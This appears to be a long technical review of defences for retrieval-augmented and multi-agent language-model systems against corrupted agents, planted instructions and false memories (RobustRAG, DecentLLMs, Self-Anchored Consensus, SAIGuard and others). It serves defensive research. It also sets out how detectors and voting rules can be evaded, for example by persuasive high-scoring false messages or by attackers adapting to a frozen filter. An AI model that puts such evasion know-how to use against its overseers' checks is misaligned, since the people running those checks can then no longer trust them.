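*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later tested keyword counting on HotpotQA, a set of questions designed to require several passages. Without an attack, Mistral 7B did about as well as with ordinary retrieval (57% against 55%), while Vicuna 7B did clearly worse (44% against 55%). Perhaps many of the questions can be answered from a single passage, which would explain why Mistral's score didn't fall. With Mistral, attacks succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 9% on Natural Questions.

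Tasks without such shortcuts are much harder. In one hidden-profile task from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, four agents must decide where to evacuate people. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together these facts rule out the bridge, but it looks usable to an agent that knows only one of them. Across 15 models and all tasks, agents with only their own share of the facts were right between 8 and 22% of the time, whereas a single agent with all the facts was right 81% of the time on average.

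RobustRAG would read each message separately and so get answers of roughly the first kind. Its keyword count would then discard "dam", which appears in only one message.

RobustRAG can have the model read passages in groups. With groups of three, one of its methods lost no accuracy on RealtimeQA when there was no attack. But the groups don't overlap, so nine messages make only three groups, and two corrupted agents can spoil two of them.

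### Later defences

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) compares whole answers instead of keywords. Its model also answers from each document separately, but a second model then judges whether each pair of answers contradict each other. "Mount Everest" and "The highest mountain is named Everest" don't, so the difference in wording no longer matters. Software finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked documents if there is a tie, and the first model writes the final answer from that group.

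The final prompt contains the full documents, so it keeps every "not". Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG with GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, scored 80.1 on biographies, compared with 81.0 for ordinary retrieval and 61.2 for RobustRAG. When the last of ten documents contained a planted instruction, ordinary retrieval's score fell to 9.8 and ReliabilityRAG's to 79. But if a false document gets into the group, the model reads all of it, including any instructions, whereas RobustRAG would have passed on a few keywords at most.

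The guarantee is also weaker, because it depends on how often the second model makes mistakes. If the model made none, the largest group would consist of exactly the honest documents whenever these are in the majority. For an imperfect model, the theorem allows at most a fifth of the documents to be false, so two corrupted messages out of nine are too many. With two out of ten, the guarantee holds only if the model wrongly reports a contradiction in fewer than one in 16 pairs of honest answers, and this limit gets stricter as the team grows. The model that Shen and colleagues use is about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. These tests have three possible labels, so they don't measure the required error rate directly, but the condition looks hard to meet. The theorem also assumes that honest answers rarely contradict each other. In the invoice example,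 if three honest colleagues miss the changed account number, they and the two corrupted ones form the largest consistent group.

Several successors from 2026 replace counting with distances between vectors. Tan and colleagues' PRA-RAG computes embeddings for subsets of the passages, finds the smallest region that contains more than half of them, and passes on a weighted average from the subset at its centre. It took about six seconds per question, while RobustRAG took 26 or 27. With Mistral 7B, attacks succeeded 1 to 3% of the time against PRA-RAG and 9 to 24% of the time against RobustRAG, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers under attack on all three question sets.

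PRA-RAG's certificate limits how far an attacker can turn the vector that represents the chosen passages, but it doesn't directly limit how much the answer can change. The average limits under attack ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. Many of these limits would permit a turn of 90 degrees, which gives a vector with zero cosine similarity to the original. The low attack success rates are better evidence that PRA-RAG works than its certificate is.

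*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each passage shifts the internal state of a separate model and removes the outliers. Quan and colleagues prove that this removes every false passage if the honest passages are in the majority, agree closely enough, and are far enough from all the false ones. The last condition assumes much of what a defence would need to show, and they say that it may not hold for every false document.

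Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, work with the answers of language-model agents instead of passages. Their rule selects the answer whose embedding is most similar to those of its nearest neighbours. In a team of nine with two corrupted agents, it uses five neighbours. The proof assumes that honest answers lie close to the correct one. If they all have a cosine similarity above 0.95 to it, the theorem guarantees only that the answer selected from nine agents has a similarity above about 0.48. "Pay the invoice" could easily be that similar to "hold the invoice", since both are about the same invoice.

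Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, instead remove the free text before voting. They object that RobustRAG certifies answers rather than actions, and that it counts copies of a passage as separate passages. Their system splits a payment into payee, amount and account. A model extracts values for these fields from each source separately, and ordinary software can compare those values exactly.

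Where a field has several independent sources, the system accepts a value only if at most k sources disagree with it and no other value meets the same condition. Here k is the number of sources an attacker might control. With nine sources and k = 2, at least seven must agree, whereas the Ensemble needs only three votes at subset size one. Because seven must agree, two corrupted sources and one honest mistake are enough to send the payment to a human. Any value that passes is correct, provided that uncorrupted sources contain the true value and the model extracts it properly. But the same model reads every source, so a systematic reading error could affect all nine at once, a weakness RobustRAG shares.

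Independent sources are also rarer than they seem. Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 people and organisations on sanctions lists and found that only about 15% had three or more separate issuing authorities. Among 450 software packages, none had three independent records of its origin. By this standard, nine colleagues who all read the same invoice count as one source for the account number.

Pandey and colleagues therefore check the account number instead of putting it to a vote. Their system pays only if the account matches the payee's name at the bank and is on a list the company approved in advance. The €18,400 payment would fail this check even if all nine colleagues recommended it, as long as the new account was not on the list.

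## DecentLLMs and Self-Anchored Consensus, which apply medians and trimming to scores

Most messages between agents can't be checked against an approved list the way an account number can. Medians and trimmed averages don't need such a list. They limit how far a minority of corrupted agents can shift a result, whatever those agents send, but they require numbers. Two recent defences for language-model teams, DecentLLMs and Self-Anchored Consensus, therefore have agents score each other's answers, then apply medians and trimming to the scores.

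### What a median needs

An agent finds the median of several numbers by sorting them and picking the middle one. Messages with several numbers each have no natural order, since (3, 8) is neither larger nor smaller than (5, 2). The usual replacement is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the points received, which requires a way to measure distance between messages but not a way to order them.

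Both kinds of median are informative only if the honest values lie close together. Suppose that n points arrive, f of them corrupted, and that all n − f honest points lie within a distance r of some centre. Let D be the distance from that centre to the geometric median. Three steps limit D:

> 1. An honest point is at most r from the centre and at least D − r from the median, so it is at least D − 2r farther from the median than from the centre.
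> 2. A corrupted point is at most D closer to the median than to the centre.
> 3. The median has the smallest total distance to the points, so (n − f)(D − 2r) ≤ f · D, which gives D ≤ 2(n − f)r / (n − 2f).

With seven points, the median is at most 2.4r from the centre if one point is corrupted, and at most 8r if three are. For the accounts agent's nine messages, two of which are corrupted, the bound is 2.8r. Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, prove this bound for systems in which many computers train one model together.

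The argument is short but loose. Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, had already proved a sharper version for ordinary straight-line distance:

> D ≤ (1 − a)r / √(1 − 2a), where a = f/n

For seven points, this gives 1.01r with one corrupted point and 1.51r with three. The geometric median is this stable because a distant point affects it only through its direction, so an attacker gains almost nothing by moving a false value from ten units away to a thousand.

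Neither formula includes the positions of the corrupted points, so the guarantee depends on how many points are corrupted, not where they are. But both formulas contain r, and the proofs don't limit how large r can be. If honest agents disagree widely, the median can be almost anywhere and still satisfy the bound.

### The middle of nine paragraphs

An agent could embed each of its nine messages and take the geometric median of the embeddings, but the result would be a vector, and the agent needs a recommendation. There are far more vectors than sentences, so the median usually isn't the embedding of any text. Software could look for a sentence whose embedding is close to the median, but the bound doesn't limit what that sentence recommends.

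Suppose three colleagues write that the company should pay, three that it should hold the payment, and three that it should ask the supplier for a new invoice. If the three groups of embeddings are equally far apart, the median lies midway between them and matches nobody's recommendation. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes the same drawback in federated learning. When honest updates form several clusters, the geometric median can fall at a point between them that represents none of the participants.

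The median can lie outside the region that the honest points span. In an example by Cambus and colleagues, about a third of the points sit at each corner of a triangle. If the points at one corner are corrupted, the honest points span only the line between the other two corners, but the median lies inside the triangle, off that line. A rule that always stays within the honest region needs more than (d + 1)f points, where d is the number of coordinates and f is the number of corrupted points. Embeddings often have 768 coordinates, so guarding against a single corrupted message this way would take at least 770 messages.

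The agent could instead pick the medoid, the message with the smallest total distance to the others. Because this is one of the actual messages, the agent can read it and act on it. Its bound is weaker, (3n − 2f)r / (n − 2f), which is 3.8r for seven messages with one corrupted and 15r with three. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the chosen message is honest. If seven honest colleagues word their reports differently and a corrupted one writes something close to the middle of them, the rule may well pick the corrupted report, and the agent then reads all of it, including any false details.

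### DecentLLMs

Scores avoid the problem of finding a sentence midway between others, because a number between two scores is also a score. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) uses scores in a system called DecentLLMs. Several worker agents answer the same question without seeing each other's answers. A separate group of evaluator agents reads the answers and scores each one from 0 (worst) to 20 (best) on five criteria: whether it contradicts known facts, invents facts, strays from the question, strays from the context, or contains faulty logic.

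Each evaluation is therefore a point with five coordinates. For every answer, the system takes the geometric median of the evaluators' points, and the answer with the highest resulting score wins. The table shows the totals out of 100 for four of the ten answers in one run. The corrupted worker had inserted advertising and changed numbers in its answer. The corrupted evaluator gave that answer full marks and all the others zero.

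| Evaluator | Worker 7 (correct) | Worker 2 (correct) | Worker 8 (wrong) | Worker 9 (corrupted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96 | 92 | 95 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 100 | 75 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 82 | 100 | 82 | 38 |
| o3 | 83 | 66 | 66 | 35 |
| o4-mini | 66 | 60 | 66 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 84 | 79 | 49 | 34 |
| Qwen3 32B | 100 | 80 | 100 | 39 |
| Corrupted evaluator | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
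| **Geometric median** | 88.2 | 80.4 | 83.0 | 28.5 |
| Average of the totals | 78.9 | 72.3 | 71.4 | 31.2 |
| Ordinary median of the totals | 84 | 79 | 82 | 34 |

Worker 7 had the highest score of the ten, so the system picked a correct answer. The last two rows show the results of applying simpler rules to the same totals. A plain average would also have chosen worker 7, because a single evaluator can't move the average much when scores must be between 0 and 100.

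Jo and Park then kept the eight honest evaluators and added more corrupted ones. DecentLLMs still chose a correct answer with six corrupted evaluators, but with seven it chose the corrupted worker's answer.

Eight of the fifteen evaluators were honest, which is still a majority, so the bound on the geometric median applies. But with seven corrupted points, even Minsker's version of the bound is 2.07r, and r was large here because the honest evaluators' scores for one wrong answer ranged from 17 to 94.

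Based on the table's figures, averaging the totals would have failed with six corrupted evaluators, so the geometric median tolerated only one more than averaging did. An ordinary median of the totals would have withstood all seven. The median of single numbers stays within the honest range as long as most evaluators are honest, and the honest evaluators gave worker 7 at least 66 points and the corrupted worker at most 39. In five dimensions, the geometric median can fall outside the honest range. The seven corrupted points all pull it in the same direction, while the eight honest ones pull in slightly different directions and partly cancel out.

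Worker 8's wrong answer scored 83.0, ahead of worker 2's correct answer. The corrupted evaluator did not cause this, since it gave both answers 0. Two honest evaluators gave the wrong answer 100. A median keeps a few dishonest evaluators from distorting the honest evaluators' opinion, but here that opinion was mistaken. An attacker can cause the same error deliberately by writing a persuasive wrong answer. Jo and Park acknowledge that the evaluators need to be more reliable.

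The C corrupted agents in this guarantee are evaluators, so the guarantee doesn't limit what a corrupted worker can achieve by writing a better text. Each evaluator in DecentLLMs also reads all the workers' answers in a single prompt, so a false message reaches every evaluator, next to the answers it competes with. In the Ablated Message Ensemble, a false message reaches only the subsets that contain it. An instruction that works on one evaluator may work on most of them, especially if they run on similar models. The experiment didn't test this with its advertisements and altered numbers. Jo and Park note that these answers scored low because they showed clear signs of malicious content.

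### The figures of 71, 64 and 50

DecentLLMs correctly answered 71 of 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Jo and Park compare it with two systems in which a leader proposes an answer and the other agents vote on it. The one that requires two-thirds of the votes answered 64 correctly, and the one that requires a simple majority answered 50.

Both comparison figures come from a simulation based on the ranking of the workers' answers. Jo and Park assume that an agent votes for any answer better than its own. With nine workers, the fourth-best answer then gets exactly two-thirds of the votes (six, including the leader's own), and the fifth-best gets a bare majority of five. The simulation always uses these answers, the worst that could pass at each threshold. A real leader would sometimes propose the best answer, so the comparison favours DecentLLMs.

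It also leaves out the obvious alternative for multiple-choice questions, counting how many workers chose each letter. The evaluators include models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the workers are small open models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, so the evaluators could probably have answered more of the questions correctly by themselves. DecentLLMs is clearly better at avoiding delays caused by corrupted leaders. Its scoring stage took about 221 seconds however many agents were corrupted, whereas a leader-based system has to start again each time a corrupted leader's proposal fails.

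### How much better than an average?

Other researchers have tried the same idea on panels of language-model judges. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) uses medians and trimmed means to combine scores when some evaluators are malicious. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *RoPoLL*. They had 13 open models score answers from three public datasets, formed panels of three judges, and replaced some of the scores with false ones.

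The advantage of the geometric median depended almost entirely on the kind of false score:

| False scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Arbitrarily large numbers, 40% of scores false | Error of about 4,951 with the average, about 9.2 with the geometric median |
| Each criterion set at random to the lowest or highest mark, 30% false | About 1.45 against 1.18 |
| All zeros, or the true scores turned upside down | Nearly the same, a difference of at most 0.3 |

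The difference in the first row is large, but an error of 9.2 is still useless on a scale from 0 to 4. With three judges and 40% false scores, at least two of the three scores are false about a third of the time, and no median can help then. Rejecting scores outside the scale would prevent this attack completely. For scores within the scale, the geometric median is a modest improvement. It does little harm when there is no corruption, increasing the error by at most 6.4% and usually by about 1%.

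The second row is the best argument for using the geometric median instead of a separate median for each criterion. Suppose the true scores on two criteria are both 2.5 out of 5, and a false judge reports 0 and 5. Each score is allowed by itself, but the pair is far from every honest pair. The geometric median takes this into account because it uses the distance over both criteria, which separate medians can't do. This is useful to a system that needs all the criteria, but DecentLLMs only needs to rank the answers, so it could add up each judge's points before taking a median.

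Acharya and colleagues also found that the judges' scores were strongly correlated, with average correlations between 0.49 and 0.71. A related measure, how often judges were close to the truth on the same answers, came out at about 0.5. If every pair of N judges has a correlation of γ, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

> N / (1 + (N − 1)γ)

For three judges and γ = 0.5, this gives 1.5. For nine it gives 1.8, and even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only two. The bound on the geometric median holds even if the judges aren't independent, but it only guarantees that the result is near the honest cluster. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, that cluster can be in the wrong place, and adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps.

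### Trimming from both ends

Trimming means discarding extreme values before averaging the rest. To decide how many to discard, the designer has to estimate how many are corrupted. If the estimate is too low, false values remain in the average, and if it is too high, honest ones are discarded. Computing the geometric median doesn't require this estimate, but its guarantee still depends on how many values are corrupted.

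Networks of sensors and robots have long used trimming to agree on a number without a central computer. *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks* (2022) sets out the steps of a common rule, W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). Each agent discards the F highest of its neighbours' values above its own and the F lowest below it, or all the values on a side that has fewer than F. It then moves to a weighted average of its own value and the remaining ones.

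Suppose F = 1 and an agent measures a temperature of 20 degrees, while its neighbours report 18, 21, 22 and 90. The agent discards 18 and 90. If it gives equal weight to its own reading and the two that remain, it moves to 21.

*Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) proves that the values an agent keeps lie within the range of honest values if at most F of its neighbours are corrupted. If a corrupted value above every honest one survived, the agent must have discarded F others that were at least as high. Those would also be corrupted, making F + 1 corrupted neighbours, one more than allowed. The same argument works at the lower end. Since this holds at every step, the honest agents' values never leave their starting range, a property that *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) includes in its definition of safety.

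Staying in the range doesn't guarantee that the agents agree. Two groups with few links between them can each discard everything from the other. Researchers therefore require the network to be r-robust (here r is a whole number, not the spread of the honest values). This means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least r neighbours outside that group. Removing k incoming links per agent lowers the robustness by at most k. Each agent running W-MSR can discard up to 2F values, so a (2F + 1)-robust network stays connected afterwards.

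### Self-Anchored Consensus trims only the low scores

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapt this rule to text. Every agent first answers the question and asks its own model how likely the answer is to be correct, on a scale from 0 to 1. Then the agents go through several rounds. In each round, an agent

1. receives its neighbours' current answers,
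2. has its own model score each of them from 0 to 1,
3. discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own,
4. gives the remaining answers and their scores to its model, which writes a revised answer or keeps the old one.

Lee and colleagues call this Self-Anchored Consensus because each agent uses its own answer as the reference point. Agents ignore senders' claims about their own reliability, so a corrupted agent can't gain influence by overstating its own. Since an agent discards at most F answers instead of 2F, the network only has to be (F + 1)-robust. The method requires many model calls, with seven agents making 91 over six rounds to answer a single question.

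An agent is reliable if it is neither corrupted nor prone to errors on the task. If at most F of a reliable agent's neighbours are unreliable, the method guarantees that every answer the agent keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score it gives to any reliable agent's answer, including its own.

The proof has two cases. If F or fewer answers score below the agent's own, the agent discards them all, and every remaining answer scores at least as high as its own, which is reliable. If more than F score below its own, the agent discards the F lowest. If it then kept an answer that scored below every reliable one, the F discarded answers would also be unreliable, because they scored no higher. The agent would then have F + 1 unreliable neighbours, which contradicts the assumption that it has at most F.

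Lee and colleagues state the property for every receiver, but it can fail for an unreliable one. Suppose such a receiver scores its own wrong answer 0.1, a corrupted answer 0.2 and all the reliable answers 0.9. No answer scores below its own, so the receiver discards nothing and keeps the corrupted answer. Lee and colleagues do mention the opposite case, in which an overconfident agent gives correct answers low scores and discards them.

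A larger gap is that discarding the lowest scores doesn't remove corrupted messages that score highly. Suppose the accounts agent sets F = 2 and scores its own assessment of the invoice at 0.80. It scores the messages from its seven honest colleagues at 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.50, and those from the two corrupted ones at 0.95 and 0.55. The agent discards 0.50 and 0.55, one honest message and one corrupted. Everything it keeps scores at least 0.60, so the guarantee holds, but the highest-scoring message is the remaining corrupted one.

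W-MSR also discards unusually high values, whereas the text version discards only low ones. Discarding high values is harmless with temperatures, because an unusually high reading is as suspicious as an unusually low one. But the best answers should receive the highest quality scores, so discarding those scores would defeat the purpose. The text version therefore loses the original guarantee against unusually high values, which is the protection needed against an attacker who can write convincingly enough to score highly.

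The guarantee also covers only the filtering step. W-MSR averages the values it keeps, and an average of numbers in the honest range is in that range too. Self-Anchored Consensus passes the remaining texts to a language model, and nothing limits how the model's revised answer depends on them, so one bad message in the prompt can be enough to corrupt it. The scoring step has a similar weakness. The agent scores all its neighbours' answers in a single call, so text in one answer could influence the scores of the others, whereas a false temperature can't change another thermometer's reading.

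### Results on MATH and HMMT-25

Lee and colleagues compare Self-Anchored Consensus with CP-WBFT, an earlier system that relies on each agent's self-reported confidence. One experiment used 100 problems from MATH, a set of school competition problems. The team had four strong agents (GPT-4o mini), two weak ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and one corrupted agent that always reported a confidence of 1.0. After six rounds, the honest agents' majority answer was correct 78 to 79% of the time with Self-Anchored Consensus and 38 to 49% with CP-WBFT, depending on the network.

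The method clearly prevented a collapse but added little else, since a single strong agent was already right 77 to 81% of the time before any discussion. It helped more with smaller open models on 500 MATH problems, where the honest majority was right 73 to 75% of the time, compared with 68% for a strong agent at the start. The weak agents improved from 42–44% to 55–60%.

The HMMT-25 experiment used problems from a 2025 university-run mathematics competition and a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Four of the seven agents ran on this model, and the other three were corrupted. Before the discussion, the honest agents solved every problem. Afterwards, their majority was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 10% under CP-WBFT.

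But four out of seven is a majority, so a vote at the start would have got every problem right, whatever the other three agents sent. The discussion took 84 of the 91 calls per problem and lowered accuracy by almost seven points.

A vote works here because the problems have short numerical answers that software can compare. Discussion might be worthwhile for questions whose answers software can't compare, but these experiments don't include any. On AIME 2025, another mathematics competition, discussion also lowered the strong agents' scores from 74–78% to 67–70%, while most of the weak agents improved.

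In all these results, the corrupted agent sends a stored answer that a weak model once gave to an unrelated question. A model that solves the problem itself will usually give such an answer a low score, and the false confidence can mislead only CP-WBFT. The corrupted agents never argued for a plausible wrong answer or tried to influence the scoring. Lee and colleagues list the single attacker behaviour among their limitations. Testing only this behaviour leaves out the top of the scale, where the guarantee is missing.

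### When the outlier is right

Medians and trimming limit the influence of values far from the others. Suppose the accounts agent asks its nine colleagues to rate the risk of fraud from 0 to 100. Six honest colleagues have missed the changed bank account and answer 5, 5, 8, 10, 10 and 12. A seventh honest colleague has noticed it and answers 95. The two corrupted colleagues answer 0.

The median is 8, and the average after discarding the two highest and two lowest values is 7.6. Both results lie within the range of the honest values, as guaranteed, and both lead to payment. The plain average is 16, so the robust rules leave the agent further from the truth than no defence would.

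The agent could act on the highest score instead, since a needless delay costs less than €18,400. But then any corrupted colleague could block any payment. Using the third-highest score would prevent this, because two corrupted colleagues can't raise it above every honest score. In this example the third-highest score is 10, so the agent would again miss the warning. As with votes over subsets, a rule that prevents any two colleagues from raising an alarm also prevents a single colleague who is right from raising one.

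A median can discard honest information even in teams that exchange internal vectors, which might seem better suited to medians than teams that write to each other. In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) studied a team in which several specialists each read part of the evidence and pass on their key-value cache, the internal numbers that a language model stores as it reads. A coordinator answers the question from these caches. Brito and Baquero point out that an honest specialist can be an outlier because it saw information that the others did not.

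Their experiments, which used 65 hidden-profile tasks from HiddenBench and a small model, Qwen3 4B, support this. The team answered 33.8% of the tasks correctly with internal states and 23.1% when the specialists wrote short texts. A majority vote among specialists who answered independently got 18.5%, the lowest result of all the methods and slightly below the 20.2% average of the specialists' individual answers. In a separate run with internal states, the team solved 21 tasks. For 10 of them, removing one particular specialist made the answer wrong. The numbers are small, but a filter that discards the most unusual specialist would put such answers at risk.

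Brito and Baquero also tested whether a filter could recognise harmful states by their size. It caught crude attacks, such as multiplying a specialist's stored numbers by eight. But when an attacker with full access to the model kept the false states as large as honest ones, the filter detected nothing, and the share of correct answers fell from 32.3% to 7.7%. A detector trained to recognise abnormal states worked no better than discarding the same number of specialists at random when the attacker took the detector into account.

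## SAIGuard and the detection and replacement of abnormal messages

A filter that discards an unusual message also discards any true information in it. The two-stage filter of Xue and colleagues is meant to avoid this by repairing suspicious messages. A detector network identifies these messages, and a reconstructor network predicts the uncorrupted vectors that should have arrived. The receiver gets these predictions along with the messages that the detector accepted.

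### Repairing vectors

Both networks learn from simulated attacks, so Xue and colleagues know which messages are false and what the honest versions were. They train the detector on labels marking the false messages and also reward it when the team does well under attack. They train the reconstructor to minimise the squared distance between its prediction and the honest vector. Its training also includes honest messages, which it should return unchanged, so that a false alarm does little harm.

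The reconstructor processes each message without access to the others. It can succeed because the attacker adds a disturbance to the honest vector, or blends the two, and is penalised for moving far from the original. The false vector therefore retains some information about the honest one. If an attacker replaced the vector completely, the reconstructor could at best produce a typical message.

The filter worked well against the attackers it had trained with. In a game where three predators hunt together, the attack lowered the team's score by 40%, and the filter brought it almost back to normal. In a traffic simulation, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% under attack and recovered to 96.4% with the filter. On a harder map, it fell from 94.9% to 88.8% and recovered to 93.2%, but the last two figures have such wide error margins that the improvement could be due to chance.

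These tests had one corrupted agent. In further tests with two corrupted agents out of four, the filter still restored cooperation but took much longer to train. The two attackers never coordinated their messages.

Xue and colleagues then froze the filter and let the attacker train against it. In the predator game, the team's score fell by about 30% in one version and 20% in another. To counter this, they trained the filter against a growing collection of attackers, each of which had learned to exploit the previous filters. This raised the expected score from 40.7 to 41.8 in the first version and from 31.9 to 35.4 in the second. Neither filter has a certificate, so there is no guaranteed limit on how often the detector accepts a false message, and an accepted message reaches the receiver unchanged.

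### How SAIGuard flags a message

Labelled attacks are easy to get in a simulation, but a defender of a language-model team doesn't know what the next attack will look like. In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a detector on labelled conversations and cut the outgoing links of every agent the detector flags. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained this detector on injected instructions and tested it on false memories. It rated a corrupted agent as more suspicious than an honest one only 60 to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In their main tests with false memories on the same questions, the figure was 94 to 96%.

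Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, train on normal runs only and flag whatever differs from them. The check takes place before the receiving agent reads the message:

1. An encoder turns each agent's role, memory, tools and history into a vector. It also embeds the new message, and SAIGuard attaches this embedding to the receiver's vector.
2. A graph network, which updates each agent's vector using those of its neighbours, estimates how the message would spread through the team. Each of its two layers stands for one round of communication. The network doesn't reproduce the agents' reasoning.
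3. A decoder tries to reproduce the resulting vectors. It has only practised on normal runs, so it should do badly on unfamiliar ones.
4. SAIGuard flags the message if the reconstruction error for any agent, or for the team as a whole, exceeds a threshold.

The threshold comes from the errors on normal runs:

> threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the errors from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the errors follow a bell curve.

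Suppose nine normal runs produce errors of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5 and 4.0. The median is 1.1. The distances from it are 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.9, and their median, the MAD, is 0.2. The threshold is 1.1 + 3 × 1.4826 × 0.2, or about 1.99. The more familiar rule of the mean plus three standard deviations would give a threshold above 4, because the one unusual run raises both the mean and the standard deviation. The median rule is stricter, but it would flag that run even though nothing was wrong with it.

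If the errors followed a bell curve, about 0.13% of them would exceed the threshold by chance. With eight agents to check, roughly 1% of honest messages would trigger a false alarm. The true rate may be higher, because Shi and colleagues calibrate the threshold on the training runs, and a decoder usually makes larger errors on new data.

All of this concerns honest messages. The threshold doesn't prevent a false message from producing a small error, and one with an error of 1.5 gets through, so SAIGuard has no certificate either.

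On a test set of false memories, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of the harmful messages, and 98.4% of its alarms were correct. If three in eight messages were harmful, as the set-up suggests, SAIGuard again flagged about 1% of honest messages. Most teams will see far fewer attacks, and if one message in 1,000 is harmful, the same error rates produce about ten false alarms for every correct one.

Removing the simulated spread lowered the combined score for precision and recall only from 98.7 to 96.0. Shi and colleagues motivate the simulation with a trial in which an attack changed no single agent's vector by more than 3% but changed the team's combined vector by 52%. If the combined vector is an average, this can happen only when the agents' normal vectors nearly cancel out, so the large percentage may reflect a small starting value more than a large effect.

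The version of the procedure that checks all messages at once also has a gap. After an alarm, it finds the harmful messages by comparing each agent's error with the threshold for agents. If only the error for the whole team is too high, no agent's error exceeds that threshold, so the procedure as written lets every message through.

### What each detector treats as normal

Other detectors that work without labelled attacks differ mainly in what they compare an agent with. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) uses the earlier rounds of the same conversation. It retrains an encoder and decoder after every round and removes the agent with the largest reconstruction error. In one example with four agents, this removed a corrupted agent after the first round and an honest but mistaken one after the second, and the remaining two agreed on the right answer. A weakness is that an agent that lies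 from the start is part of the training data until the detector removes it. Zhou and colleagues also prove a limit on the information that the agents' representations share, but not on how far a false message can change an answer.

BlindGuard classifies an agent as normal if it resembles the rest of the team. It computes the average cosine similarity between each agent's vector and everyone's, and treats the agents with the lowest averages as corrupted. Miao and colleagues have no attacks to train on, so they simulate them by adding random noise to the embeddings of normal messages. These simulated attacks may look quite different from a lie in fluent prose.

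*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents XG-Guard, which compares each agent with the "theme" of the conversation, an average over all the agents' messages. It does this for whole messages and for individual tokens, so it can show which words led it to flag an agent. In one case, these included "should be accepted as accurate".

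BlindGuard and XG-Guard both cut off the three most unusual agents. This suited Miao and colleagues' tests, in which exactly three agents were corrupted, but a real defender doesn't know how many are corrupted. In the invoice example, with two corrupted colleagues, cutting off three would always remove at least one honest colleague.

BlindGuard could easily cut off the wrong colleague. Suppose six honest colleagues miss the changed bank account and recommend paying, the two corrupted colleagues also recommend paying, and only one colleague warns about the account. Say the eight recommendations to pay have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.7 to the warning. Including each message's similarity of 1 to itself, the average is 0.89 for a recommendation to pay and 0.73 for the warning, so BlindGuard would first cut off the colleague who sent the warning.

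SAIGuard doesn't depend on the current team in this way, because it learns what is normal from past runs. If those runs contained honest warnings about changed accounts, a new warning may not stand out. But fraud is rare, so such warnings will probably be rare in the training data too.

### The comparison with XG-Guard

Shi and colleagues tested teams of eight agents with three attack instances, using GPT-4o mini by default. They arranged the agents in a chain, a tree, a star or a random network and let them discuss each task for three rounds after their first answers. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the four networks.

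| Attack | No defence | XG-Guard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | 19.26 | 9.06 | 8.49 |
| Attacks through tools | 54.06 | 17.51 | 9.62 |
| False memories | 51.16 | 38.99 | 3.36 |
| Messages altered in transit | 13.99 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| **Average** | 34.62 | 16.51 | 5.37 |

SAIGuard did best in every row, but about four-fifths of its average lead over XG-Guard comes from its results on false memories. On injected instructions the two are nearly equal, and in the star network G-Safeguard did better than SAIGuard (7.1% against 10.2%, where lower is better).

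XG-Guard's figure of 38.99% is surprisingly high. When Pan and colleagues tested XG-Guard, their own system, on false memories from the same source, it reduced the attack success rate from 18–27% to 2–6%. In Shi and colleagues' tests, XG-Guard, BlindGuard and G-Safeguard all ended up between 39 and 40%. Three of the eight agents, or 37.5%, were corrupted, so the measure probably includes the corrupted agents' own answers. If so, these defences could hardly get below 37.5%, because cutting off a corrupted agent protects the others but leaves its own answer wrong.

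In Shi and colleagues' tests, SAIGuard replaces the malicious prompts it detects with harmless ones, so the agent that would have been corrupted behaves honestly. This probably explains part of SAIGuard's advantage in accuracy, since most tasks count as solved if at least half of the agents give the right answer. SAIGuard averaged 89.8%, compared with 80.1% for XG-Guard and 63.8% without a defence.

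Replacing the prompt is a sensible remedy when an attack arrives from outside in text that the defender can intercept, but it can't help against an agent that an attacker fully controls. Shi and colleagues tested SAIGuard against existing attack methods and didn't let an attacker adapt to it. Xue and colleagues' single filter failed when an attacker could adapt to it.

### Replacing a message without a reconstructor

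In the older filter, the reconstructor's output is the repaired message. SAIGuard's decoder also produces vectors, but they describe the agents' states after the simulated spread, and a language-model agent couldn't read them. SAIGuard uses only the size of the reconstruction error, and only for detection, so any replacement message has to come from somewhere else.

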